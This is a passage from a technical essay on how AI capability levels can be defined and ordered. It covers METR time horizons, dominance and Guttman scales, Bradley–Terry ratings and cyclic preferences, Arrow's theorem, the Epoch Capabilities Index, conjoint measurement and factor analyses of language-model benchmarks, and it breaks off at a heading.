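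All three schemes allow a system to pass something hard and fail something easier. The OECD's experts found that language models met some level 3 requirements for problem solving but were too unreliable to be at that level. The OECD's scales also place one weakness at different levels. On the knowledge scale, AI stops making things up at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the two scales on this point.

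ADeLe and METR hide much of the unevenness by fitting a curve that can only fall. If the curve is at 50% at grade 4, it must be above 50% at grade 3, however the system did on the grade 3 questions. METR's results are uneven even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. All of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if a task's length fixed the chance of success. Some tasks of a given length are easy for a given system and others are too hard for it, so it will often solve a long task and fail a shorter one.

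Some unevenness comes from putting the standards in the wrong order. Microsoft reports that one model can score above 90% on some "reasoning" benchmarks and below 15% on others, and attributes this to the different demands of the questions. Better grading explains such cases but can't remove real differences of profile. METR's November update included tasks that rely on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system with a horizon of many hours on checkable software tasks can still fail at work that relies on judgement.

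Levels based on success rates are easier to defend than levels based on single tasks. If a system's success rate falls from each grade to the next, then solving half the tasks at one grade implies solving at least half at every lower grade. A tester can check whether the rates fall this way before fitting any curve. METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes would be a poor place for several boundaries, because the success rates there are so similar that a system could pass at 15 minutes and fail at 4 by chance alone. A level of this kind supports a claim only about the share of tasks a system will solve, not about any particular task.

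## Putting the classes in order and giving them numbers

Classes become levels only once they have an order. The most cautious way to order them is by dominance, where one class is higher than another if its members solve everything the other's members solve and at least one more task. When all the systems in a class solve the same set of tasks, this just means comparing sets. If A's set contains B's, and B's contains C's, then A's contains C's, so dominance is transitive.

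Dominance usually gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, such as the programmer and the chemist in the first section. If two systems each had an even chance of solving each of ten tasks, one system's solved tasks would include all of the other's only about 11% of the time, and with twenty tasks less than 1%. Real systems can be ranked more often than that because some tasks are easier for all of them, but a single exception prevents dominance. For example, neither of the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified dominates the other, because each solved tasks that the other failed.

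Luck also creates exceptions. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and another has an 80% chance. If each system tries every task once, the better system will solve everything the weaker one solves in only about one of 4,000 such comparisons. A tester who wants to use dominance should therefore compare success rates over many runs.

Dominance ranks exactly the pairs on which all weightings of the tasks agree. If A dominates B, A gets the higher total whatever the weights, as long as every task counts for something. If neither dominates, each solves a task that the other fails, and a tester can put either one on top by giving enough weight to a task that only it solves. An ordinary total score ranks these pairs too, but only because somebody decided that every task should count equally.

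### Nested sets and branching sets

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman studied the case in which dominance ranks everything. On a Guttman scale, every solved set is nested inside the next larger one, so each system solves the easiest tasks up to some point and fails the rest. A tester can then tell from a total score of six exactly which six tasks the system solved, and ten tasks allow only 11 solved sets instead of 1,024. If any two systems each solve a task the other fails, the results don't form a Guttman scale. The item response formula gives a Guttman scale when the slope a is so large that success jumps from impossible to certain as θ passes b, but a tester can see the nesting in the results without using θ.

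Few sets of tasks are that tidy. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) describe a theory for the rest. They began it in 1985 because they thought it debatable whether competence can be measured at all. They also considered the few dozen ordered categories of a standardised test far too coarse. Their theory replaces a student's score with a knowledge state, the set of problem types the student has mastered. A knowledge structure lists the possible states, always including the empty set and the full set.

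One of their examples has four problem types, a to d, and eight possible states: nothing, a, d, ab, ad, abc, abd and abcd. In these states, b requires a, c requires b, and d is independent of the others. If a, b and c were programming tasks and d a chemistry task, neither a system in state abc nor a system in state d would rank above the other, although their total scores are 3 and 1. A Guttman scale is the special case in which the states form a single chain.

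A skill can also have alternative sets of prerequisites. In a ten-item example from beginning algebra, with 34 possible states, every student who can graph a line from its equation can also plot a point, add integers and do two other elementary things. Each of these students has also mastered either graphing integer functions or both exponents and multiplying binomials. No single ranking of the ten items by difficulty can express these alternatives.

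The full algebra structure may have 650 problem types and many millions of states, but an adaptive test finds a student's state in 25 to 35 questions. When the structure implies that a student is ready to learn a problem type, the student succeeds about 93% of the time.

Only part of this carries over to AI. A knowledge space is a structure in which combining any two states gives another possible state. For students, Doignon and Falmagne tie this to the idea that knowing more never prevents somebody from learning something new. For AI, the justification is that a developer can send each task to whichever of two models solves it, if software counts as part of the system. But the predictions about readiness to learn have no obvious counterpart, because developers don't teach models one problem type at a time. Building a structure also takes a huge amount of assessment data. Millions of students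 have used the algebra software, while testers have results for perhaps a few hundred AI systems. A state may be missing from those results only because nobody has built a system with it yet.

### Ratings from contests

Some rankings of AI systems don't use solved tasks at all. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The usual way to turn such votes into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Each system gets a positive strength s, and

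P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A system of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75% of contests. If a system's rating is the logarithm of its strength, its chance of winning follows the item response formula, with a = 1 and the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

Twenty systems form 190 pairs, but the model describes them with only 19 free numbers, so it can be right only if the pairs follow a strict pattern. Part of that pattern is stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

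- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

The Bradley–Terry model always implies strong transitivity. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that an order needs only weak transitivity. If weak transitivity holds, systems that beat each other exactly half the time belong to the same class, and the classes are separate and ordered, so contests can produce levels without ratings.

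Fitting ratings when only weak transitivity holds can put systems in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives essentially this example: A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Weak transitivity holds, with A first, B second and C third, but strong transitivity fails because it would require A to beat C at least 88% of the time. When all pairs play equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks systems by total wins. After 100 contests per pair, A has 120 wins and B has 128, so B gets the higher rating although it usually loses to A, and more contests would not correct this.

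### When wins go round in a circle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Weak transitivity fails, so no order fits all three results. At these rates, after 100 contests per pair, every system has won 100 and lost 100. The model therefore gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points.

A system D that wins exactly half its contests against each of A, B and C gets the same rating as they do, but it behaves differently from A, because A beats B 60% of the time and D beats B only 50% of the time. A tester who assigned levels by rating would put all four systems on one level, even though equal ratings show only that systems win equally often overall.

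Such a circle can arise even when A, B and C have a clear order on each kind of question. Suppose a third of the questions are about mathematics, where A is best, then B, then C. Another third are about programming, where the order is B, C, A, and the rest are about writing, where it is C, A, B. Then A beats B on mathematics and writing, B beats C on mathematics and programming, and C beats A on programming and writing, which is two thirds of the questions in each case.

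To measure how far a set of results departs from what ratings can represent, a tester can add up the log-odds round a circle of comparisons. The log-odds of a result are the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, so a 60% win rate gives ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A against B are A's rating minus B's. The log-odds for A against B, B against C and C against A therefore add up to zero, because the ratings cancel. Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero round every circle and the comparisons connect all the systems, then ratings exist that fit the results exactly. In the 60% circle, the log-odds add up to about 1.22.

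If the sums aren't zero, combinatorial Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds into a part that ratings can represent and a cyclic part. With three systems and equal numbers of contests, the cyclic part of each result is a third of the sum round the circle. The cyclic share is the sum of the squared cyclic parts divided by the sum of the squared log-odds. It is 100% for the circle in which each system beats the next 60% of the time.

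The cyclic share measures how badly ratings fit, so it can be above zero even when wins don't go round in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, the order A, B, C fits perfectly and strong transitivity holds. But under the model, the first two win rates would imply that A beats C about 84% of the time. The log-odds for A against B, B against C and C against A are 0.847, 0.847 and −0.847, which add up to 0.847, so the cyclic share is one ninth.

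### How cyclic are contests between language models?

Xing applied this measure to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs with too few remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, sampling noise would produce a share of 2.5% on average, and a share of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess was largest for coding questions.

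So the model is slightly wrong for these votes. After allowing for noise, the best ratings lose about 0.0013 bits per vote (a fair coin toss carries one bit). The votes also pool many questions and voters, which can create circles by itself, as the example of mathematics, programming and writing shows. The missing ties are a more serious limitation for defining levels, because ties are the most direct evidence of whether two models are alike.

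Comparisons between models look less orderly on individual questions. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had two AI judges compare every pair among twenty models on 80 questions, each in five wordings. They counted circles of three and four models, including cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie. The more circles a question produced, the further its ranking tended to be from Arena's. They measured this distance on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones. Using only the least cyclic comparisons reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.083 to 0.070 with an open model from the Prometheus family.

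Filtering out circles is a sensible way to clean up a leaderboard but a risky way to form levels. Some circles come from a judge's carelessness and others from real differences in what the models are good at, and the filter removes both. Agreement with Arena can't be used to distinguish the two kinds, because Arena's ranking is a single order and can't contain circles.

Another approach is to keep the circles and model them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, any set of preferences splits in exactly one way into a transitive and a cyclic component, and it builds a model with a term for each. Okahara and colleagues estimate both components together with the probability that weak transitivity holds. If it may not hold, they offer a "blockwise ranking", in which every member of a higher block credibly beats every member of every lower block. They prove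 that there is always exactly one such ranking with the most blocks.

The method was tried on dominance among animals, but it would suit AI contests equally well. Its blocks have a reliable order, which is mostly what a buyer wants. But the blocks are not classes of similar systems. The three systems in the 60% circle share a block no matter how many contests they play, because any way of dividing them into two groups leaves each group with a system that tends to lose to one in the other.

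### Environments as voters

The circle with three kinds of question is an old problem in voting theory, if the kinds of question are treated as voters and the systems as candidates. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares agents by a literal vote among environments, which give an agent observations and rewards as a video game does. Each environment in an infinite list votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The result then depends on which sets of environments count as big enough to win.

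A majority won't do. In the earlier example, mathematics and writing favour A over B, mathematics and programming favour B over C, but only mathematics favours both, and one kind out of three is not a majority. Alexander instead uses a collection of winning sets that logicians call an ultrafilter. It has four properties:

- the empty set does not win;
- any set that contains a winning set also wins;
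- the overlap of two winning sets wins;
- for any set of environments, either it or the set of all the others wins.

The environments fall into three sets: those where A earns more, those where B earns more and those where they earn the same. No two of these sets can both win, because their overlap is empty. They can't all lose either, because their three complements would then all win, and those have an empty overlap too. So exactly one set wins, and it determines whether A is more intelligent, B is, or they are equal.

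The order is also transitive. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, the overlap of the two sets is also a winning set, and A beats C everywhere in it. The same argument shows that ties are transitive. Ties therefore form equivalence classes, and these classes are ordered. This meets all of Hempel's requirements for a quasi-series without defining a quantity of intelligence.

With finitely many environments, however, the method fails because it relies on only one of them. The overlap of all the winning sets must itself be a winning set. If it contained two or more environments, we could split it into two smaller sets, one of which would have to be a winning set. But every winning set contains the overlap, so none can be smaller than it. The overlap therefore contains a single environment, and the result in that environment decides every comparison.

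This is a case of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies to elections with finitely many voters and at least three candidates. Suppose a rule combines the voters' rankings into one collective ranking. If it follows the voters whenever they all agree, and ranks any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, then one voter is a dictator, whose preferences always decide the collective ranking. In Alexander's version, the voters are environments and the candidates are the three possible verdicts on A and B. A dictator would be a very poor test of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that earns the same reward in that one environment by blindly repeating a fixed list of actions.

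Kirman and Sondermann found in 1972 that infinitely many voters can be without a dictator, because some ultrafilters, called free ultrafilters, have none. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody can carry out the comparison. Alexander accepts this and values the definition for the theorems it allows.

Even if computation were not a problem, the results of any test people could run would not affect the order under a free ultrafilter. No finite set of environments can decide the order, because the splitting argument would otherwise make one of those environments a dictator. If A beats B in the first million environments and B beats A in all the others, B ranks higher.

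The order also ignores breadth. If every environment concerned either programming or chemistry, only one of those two sets would ever affect comparisons. Alexander proves that an agent that acts like agent A in some environments and like agent B in the rest always ties with A or with B. An agent that combined the skills of the programmer and the chemist would therefore only tie with one of them.

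Ordinary pass-or-fail tests avoid Arrow's problem in a much simpler way. The systems are the candidates, and each task counts as a vote for any system that solves it over any that doesn't. Tasks that systems A and B both solve favour neither, so A's lead over B in votes equals A's total score minus B's. The majority votes therefore follow the order of the total scores and can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arrow's theorem assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order, whereas a pass-or-fail task can only sort systems into two groups. Cycles become possible again when graders use finer marks or judges compare answers directly.

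### Who decides the size of a step

An order doesn't show how much higher one level is than another, so it doesn't support some common arithmetic, such as averaging. If one system is at level 1 in language and level 5 in vision, and another is at level 3 in both, their averages are equal. Relabelling the top level from 5 to 10 keeps the order but gives the first system the higher average.

With its Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI tries to do more than put models in order. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how Epoch AI uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of benchmarks and the ability of models together. In effect, the item response formula treats a whole benchmark as one task and gives the model's expected score instead of its chance of success. The slope differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5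 150. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the index isn't tied to an outside measure such as hours of work, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

Choosing 130 and 150 sets only the scale's zero and unit, so it is harmless. The choice of curve matters more. Suppose three models came out a year apart and scored 20%, 50% and 80% on one benchmark. The table shows how far apart their capabilities are under the index's curve (first row) and two other curves. All three curves rise smoothly from 0 to 1 and put the models in the same order.

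| Curve for the expected score, where x is capability | From 20% to 50% | From 50% to 80% | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) | 1.39 | 1.39 | Steady |
| 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 1.13 | 0.84 | Slowing down |
| exp(−exp(−x)) | 0.84 | 1.13 | Speeding up |

No data from a single benchmark could show which row is right. Adding benchmarks does not help if each can have its own rising curve, because one can stretch the capability scale in any way that keeps the order, adjust every benchmark's curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. The index has definite intervals only because the benchmarks' curves are assumed to be the same except in position and slope.

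This assumption may not hold, because people design benchmarks to tell the latest models apart, so newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply. Scores on them would then rise quickly even if progress were steady. The formula can account for the faster rise with a steeper slope instead of faster progress, but only if the new benchmark's curve has the assumed shape. A sudden bend in the index might therefore come from the models or from a change in the tests.

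Time horizons have the same problem, even though hours have a real zero and a real unit. A move from 5 hours to 12 adds more hours than all earlier progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is only a little more than one doubling. Both descriptions are correct about hours, but we can't tell from the hours which one describes the change in capability.

The evidence for the order is stronger than the evidence for the intervals. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler item response model, in which every task has the same slope, to openly available results on single tasks. Its ranking of 74 models correlates at 0.84 with the ranking from Epoch AI's index. The two use different mixtures of benchmarks, so this is decent support for a rough common order. The comparison uses only ranks, so stretching either scale would not change the result.

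### When equal steps are justified

Intervals don't always come from an arbitrary choice. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey published additive conjoint measurement, a theory for cases where two things jointly affect a third, as a system's ability and a task's easiness affect the success rate. The theory uses only the order of the success rates, so nobody has to assume a curve. If that order meets certain conditions, systems and tasks can be given numbers such that a higher sum always goes with a higher success rate, and those numbers form an interval scale.

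One condition, called single cancellation, is that the order of the systems is the same on every task and the order of the tasks is the same for every system. The programmer and the chemist violate it.

Another condition, double cancellation, compares steps between systems with steps between tasks. The success rates below meet the first condition, since they fall from left to right in every row and from top to bottom in every column.

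| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Middling system | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Weak system | 55% | 45% | 20% |

The strong system does better on the hard task (60%) than the weak system does on the easy one (55%), so the step from weak to strong must be larger than the step from hard to easy. The weak system does better on the medium task (45%) than the middling system does on the hard one (40%), so the step from weak to middling must be smaller than the step from hard to medium. Subtracting the second pair of steps from the first shows that the step from middling to strong must be larger than the step from medium to easy. The strong system should then do better on the medium task than the middling system does on the easy one, but it scores 70% and the middling system scores 80%. No way of adding a number for the system to a number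 for the task can therefore produce all these scores, whatever the curve.

Data may pass such a test, but passing in a small table isn't enough to determine the spacing, because the theory has further conditions, including one that requires steps fine enough to match against one another. With few systems and tasks, many different spacings satisfy all the inequalities. Adding more closely spaced systems and tasks narrows the range of spacings that fit, so the data increasingly determine the spacing.

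This justification doesn't apply to the index as it stands, because the slopes differ between benchmarks, which violates single cancellation. Take two benchmarks of difficulty 0 with slopes of 1 and 2. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the first and 88% on the second, while a model with a capability of −1 should score 27% and 12%. The second benchmark is therefore easier for the strong model but harder for the weak one. A more general theory, polynomial conjoint measurement, covers formulas that multiply as well as add, but it has its own conditions. Checking them requires results for the same models on the same benchmarks, and many of those results don't exist.

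Some testers instead keep only the tasks that fit the Rasch model, which is the item response model with equal slopes. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a tradition built on this model that requires the data to fit the model, rather than changing the model to fit the data. Its followers also require a scale to work the same way whichever items and raters they use. Success rates that truly follow the Rasch model satisfy the cancellation conditions, so this is a legitimate way to get intervals. However, the scale describes only the tasks they keep. If the discarded tasks are the ones on which systems have unusual strengths, the scale will be neat because it leaves those strengths out.

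Even a scale that passes every test has equal steps only in a limited sense. Two steps between systems are equal if each offsets the same difference in difficulty between tasks. This is a fact about behaviour on the stated tasks, so a tester can say that one system's lead over a second is twice the second's lead over a third. That doesn't mean the larger lead is worth twice as much to an employer or adds twice as much danger. A small step could take a system from nearly completing a cyberattack to completing it, while a much larger one might change nothing that a regulator cares about.

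## Whether a hidden trait is still needed

A tester can sort systems into classes and rank the classes using only test results. Many researchers still think of capability as something underlying the results, although they disagree about what it is.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, hold that a hidden trait is real and causes the results, and that psychologists who use trait models can't consistently believe anything less. A psychologist who calls a weighted sum of answers an "estimate" of extraversion assumes that there is something to estimate and that the sum could be wrong. They admit that a model's good fit doesn't prove the trait exists, but they count it as evidence.

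Most test data compare different people at one time, so in their view the data support only the claim that differences in the trait cause differences in scores between people. They give the example of John, whose level of intelligence goes with a 70% chance of answering a certain question correctly. This could mean that John would succeed in 70% of attempts, or that 70% of people at his level would always succeed and the other 30% never would. Nobody can find out which, because John would have to forget the question after every attempt.

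A language model forgets the question if each conversation starts afresh, so AI testers can find out which possibility holds. METR's repeated runs look more like the second, because a system usually either solves a given task every time or fails it every time. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a hidden trait can be a cause only if it is a cause within the individual. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2017), grants that this objection shows how strong the assumptions behind trait models are. AI testers could also investigate whether a trait is a cause within one system, by training that system further and checking whether its results on all the tasks rise together. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, describes Hood's milder view that researchers can use trait models without committing themselves to the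 trait's existence.

The psychometrician Roderick McDonald treated a trait as shorthand for behaviour over a large domain of tasks. On this view, a system's ability in chemistry is the share of all possible chemistry tasks that it would solve, and a test is a sample of those tasks. The trait doesn't have to cause anything, but somebody has to decide which tasks belong to the domain and in what proportions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, and they see no reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence.

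Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a capability is a disposition, a stable pattern in what a system would do as the demands on it change. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, a system's capability in arithmetic is how its chance of answering correctly would change as the numbers got longer or the problems took more steps. They write this pattern as p(v | π, θ), the chance of behaviour v in context π, given a system with hidden properties θ. The tester keeps the system fixed and varies π.

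This account keeps a hidden trait, θ, and requires that properties of the system and the task jointly cause the behaviour, so it is not purely behavioural. But the tester doesn't have to know the mechanism, just as one can measure the force that breaks a glass without a theory of its molecules.

The three accounts differ most clearly over two systems that would give the same results on every possible task. On McDonald's account, the two have the same ability. No measurement of the kind Voudouris and colleagues describe could separate them. A realist can still say that they differ, as Block said his lookup machine and Aunt Bertha do.

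### A hidden variable that always fits

How strongly a good fit supports a hidden trait depends on how hard a good fit is to get. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, show that without further requirements, a good fit is always possible.

Suppes and Zanotti start from the usual test for a common cause. A disease explains why fever and headaches tend to occur together if, among people with the disease, headaches are equally common with and without a fever, and the same holds among people without the disease. In general, a hidden variable passes the test if the results are independent once its value is fixed. Suppes and Zanotti prove that for any finite number of two-valued results, such as solved or failed, a hidden variable that passes this test exists exactly when the results have a joint distribution, which is a single set of probabilities covering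 every possible pattern of results.

Suppose 100 systems attempt one programming task and one chemistry task. The hidden variable can simply number the four possible patterns.

| Hidden variable | Programming task | Chemistry task | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | Failed | 10 |
| 2 | Solved | Failed | 40 |
| 3 | Failed | Solved | 40 |
| 4 | Solved | Solved | 10 |

Every system with the value 2 solves the programming task and fails the chemistry task. Once we know the value, we can learn nothing more about one result from the other, so the variable passes the test. It would pass with any numbers in the last column. With ten tasks, the same construction needs 1,024 values, one for each possible solved set. The "trait" is the system's solved set under another name, and its values are the classes a tester gets by grouping systems with identical solved sets. Suppes and Zanotti themselves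 say that the variable's artificial character "severely limits its scientific interest".

The joint distribution condition is rarely a problem. Any complete record of which systems solved which tasks meets it, because the share of systems with each pattern of results is the required probability. The condition can fail when the figures come from separate studies. Suppes and Zanotti imagine three results, X, Y and Z, with every pair perfectly opposed. This is impossible, because if X is always the opposite of Y, and Y is always the opposite of Z, then X always equals Z. When each result comes out either way half the time, the three pairwise correlations must add up to at least −1 and at most 1 plus twice the smallest correlation. Correlations taken from three different collections of systems could break this rule, and then no hidden variable could explain them.

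The artificial variable is a single number, so finding that one hidden number fits the results means little. As the variable goes from 1 to 4, the result on the programming task goes from failed to solved, back to failed and then to solved again, which is not how an amount of ability should work. A trait model needs extra requirements to have any content. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* gives a simple one, that the variable must make two results equally likely at each of its values. Such a variable exists only when the correlation between the two results is not negative. In the table it is −0.6, so no variable can meet this requirement.

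### What a single rising trait rules out

A more natural requirement is that having more of the trait never lowers the chance of success on any task. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986) proved in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* that every single-trait model meeting this requirement implies a property called conditional association, whatever the exact shape of its success curves. They assumed that results are independent once the trait is fixed. Conditional association means that, within any group of systems selected by their results on some of the tasks, two scores on the remaining tasks cannot be negatively correlated if neither score ever goes down when a system solves more of those tasks.

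The proof is short when each score is the result on one task. Let the chances of success be p₁(θ) and p₂(θ), both rising with the trait θ, and draw two systems at random. The one with more of the trait has at least as good a chance on both tasks, so the product

(p₁(θ) − p₁(θ′)) × (p₂(θ) − p₂(θ′))

is never negative. Its average over all draws is twice the covariance of the two chances, so that covariance is not negative either. Because results are independent once θ is fixed, the results themselves have the same covariance. Selecting systems by their results on other tasks changes how much of the trait the selected systems tend to have, but it doesn't change the curves, so the argument holds in every selected group.

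The part about selected groups is essential. Suppose 100 systems attempt two programming tasks and two chemistry tasks. A system solves both programming tasks if it has programming skill and neither if it doesn't, and the same holds for chemistry. Thirty-five systems have both skills, 35 have neither, 15 have only programming skill and 15 have only chemistry skill. Over the whole collection, every pair of tasks is positively correlated (1 within a subject and 0.4 between subjects), so a single trait looks plausible.

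Now select the 30 systems that solved exactly one of the second programming task and the second chemistry task. Fifteen of them can only program and 15 can only do chemistry, so on the two first tasks each system solves one and fails the other. The correlation is −1, and no single rising trait can produce that. (The ring of four systems in the eight-task example fails even without any selection, because the two systems that solve task 1 are the two that fail task 5.)

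Positive correlations between benchmarks are the usual argument for a general capability in AI. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, show that positive correlations can't distinguish one trait from several. Another popular check is whether success on each task becomes more likely as the score on the other tasks rises, but this can't distinguish them either. A test with five questions on one trait and five on an unrelated trait passes both checks.

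Testing conditional association in full is infeasible for a test of realistic length, because it requires a huge number of comparisons and most patterns of results never occur. Ellis and Sijtsma propose a partial test instead. For each pair of tasks, the analyst uses the other tasks to predict both results, groups the test-takers by the sum of the two predictions, and looks for negative correlations between the two results within the groups. In simulations, the test controlled the rate of false alarms. It detected a second trait more often than an older test based on plain sums when samples were large and one trait was more important than the other. The older test did better with small samples and two equally important traits. *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT* (2025) compares 20 further tests of this general type.

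Such tests are worth running because a trait claim could fail them. Sühr and colleagues complain that many trait claims about language models haven't faced a test they could fail. For instance, researchers have called models' personality scores human-like because their averages are close to people's. But people's averages are near the middle of the scale, and a model that always picks the same answer can also end up there, because agreeing raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others.

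However, a failed test doesn't rule out every kind of single trait. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models propensities, such as risk aversion, where too much or too little can cause failure. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, and a system will miss it if it is too cautious or too reckless. If one task required a lot of caution and another required very little, success on the two tasks could be negatively correlated even though a single trait determined both.

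### Recovering the trait from unlimited results

Conditional association is necessary for a single rising trait but doesn't guarantee one. Ellis and Junker (1997), in *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models*, worked out what else is needed when the list of tasks never ends. A useful trait of this kind exists exactly when the results satisfy

- conditional association;
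- vanishing conditional dependence, which means that any few tasks become independent of one another as the analyst takes more and more of the other results into account.

A hidden trait is "useful" here, in the sense of Junker (1993), *Conditional Association, Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models*, if analysts can estimate it as accurately as they like by collecting enough results, the overall share of successes rises with it, and test-takers don't all have the same amount of it.

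The example with two skills satisfies the vanishing-dependence condition and fails only on conditional association. After enough tasks in both subjects, the analyst knows which skills a system has, and further results add nothing. A benchmark that contains the same question twice in different words can satisfy conditional association but fails the vanishing-dependence condition. A system that happens to know the answer to one version knows the answer to the other, and no number of results on other questions will remove that dependence.

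When both conditions hold, two analysts who each find such a trait will rank the systems in the same order, though they may space them differently. That is enough for levels, which need an order but not equal steps.

The theorem supports much of the behavioural view. Its conditions concern only observable results, and an analyst with unlimited results could work out each system's amount of the trait from them. "Has the same amount of the trait" is then an equivalence relation on long-run behaviour, which makes McDonald's position precise, at least for endless lists of tasks that satisfy both conditions.

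Saying that an endless list of tasks would reveal a trait doesn't concede that the trait is nothing more than behaviour. An endless series of thermometer readings would reveal a room's temperature, but the temperature would still cause the readings. Nor does it follow that systems at the same level on a stated test have the trait equally, because two systems can be alike on 500 tasks and differ over an endless list. Someone who believes in traits, or in McDonald's domains, can call that mismatch measurement error. A tester who defines each level by a particular test can say only that the systems are at the same level on one test and at different levels on another.

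### One large factor

Researchers have looked for hidden traits in language models mainly by factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests. This method treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to the task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2025, online February 2026), reviews two earlier studies and adds a much larger one. Burnell and colleagues analysed HELM, a collection of benchmarks, in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models in 2024. Kearns used a later version of that leaderboard and took 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm.

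| | Burnell and colleagues | Ilić and Gignac | Kearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 29 | 591 | 4,395 |
| Average correlation between tasks | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Share of variation that the largest factor explains | 33% | 66% | 72% |
| Share of that factor's variation that model size explains | About 49% | 25% | 47% |

The shares in the third row aren't strictly comparable, because Ilić and Gignac's figure is a share of all variation in the scores and the others are shares of only the variation that tasks have in common. Burnell and colleagues' model also fitted poorly. Even so, all three studies found broadly positive correlations and a large factor. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability".

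Kearns suspects that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a method that uses only scores could mistake size for an ability. To test this, Kearns built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several hidden capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It also rescales the scores, because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as size grows, while ordinary factor analysis assumes straight lines.

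| Scores | Includes model size | Fit error (RMSEA, lower is better) | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaled | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns's table shows that the dominant factor had already split in two when the scores were rescaled, and that adding size hardly changed the split. This suggests that rescaling caused the split, whereas Kearns concludes that including size reveals the factor to be an illusion. Adding size also made the fit slightly worse by most measures. It did improve two criteria that balance fit against the number of parameters, but this may only reflect the known fact that size helps to predict scores.

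Model size accounts for some of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of size from each task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is still substantial, so something other than the number of parameters must also make models good or bad at many tasks together. The amount and quality of training data are obvious candidates.

The number of factors, one or three, changed when the analyst changed the scale of the scores. This is a problem for realists, because if hidden traits cause the scores, the number of traits shouldn't depend on the scale. It is less of a problem for McDonald, since a domain average exists however many factors there are. The evidence is also getting old. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models.

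### Predicting results on held-out tasks

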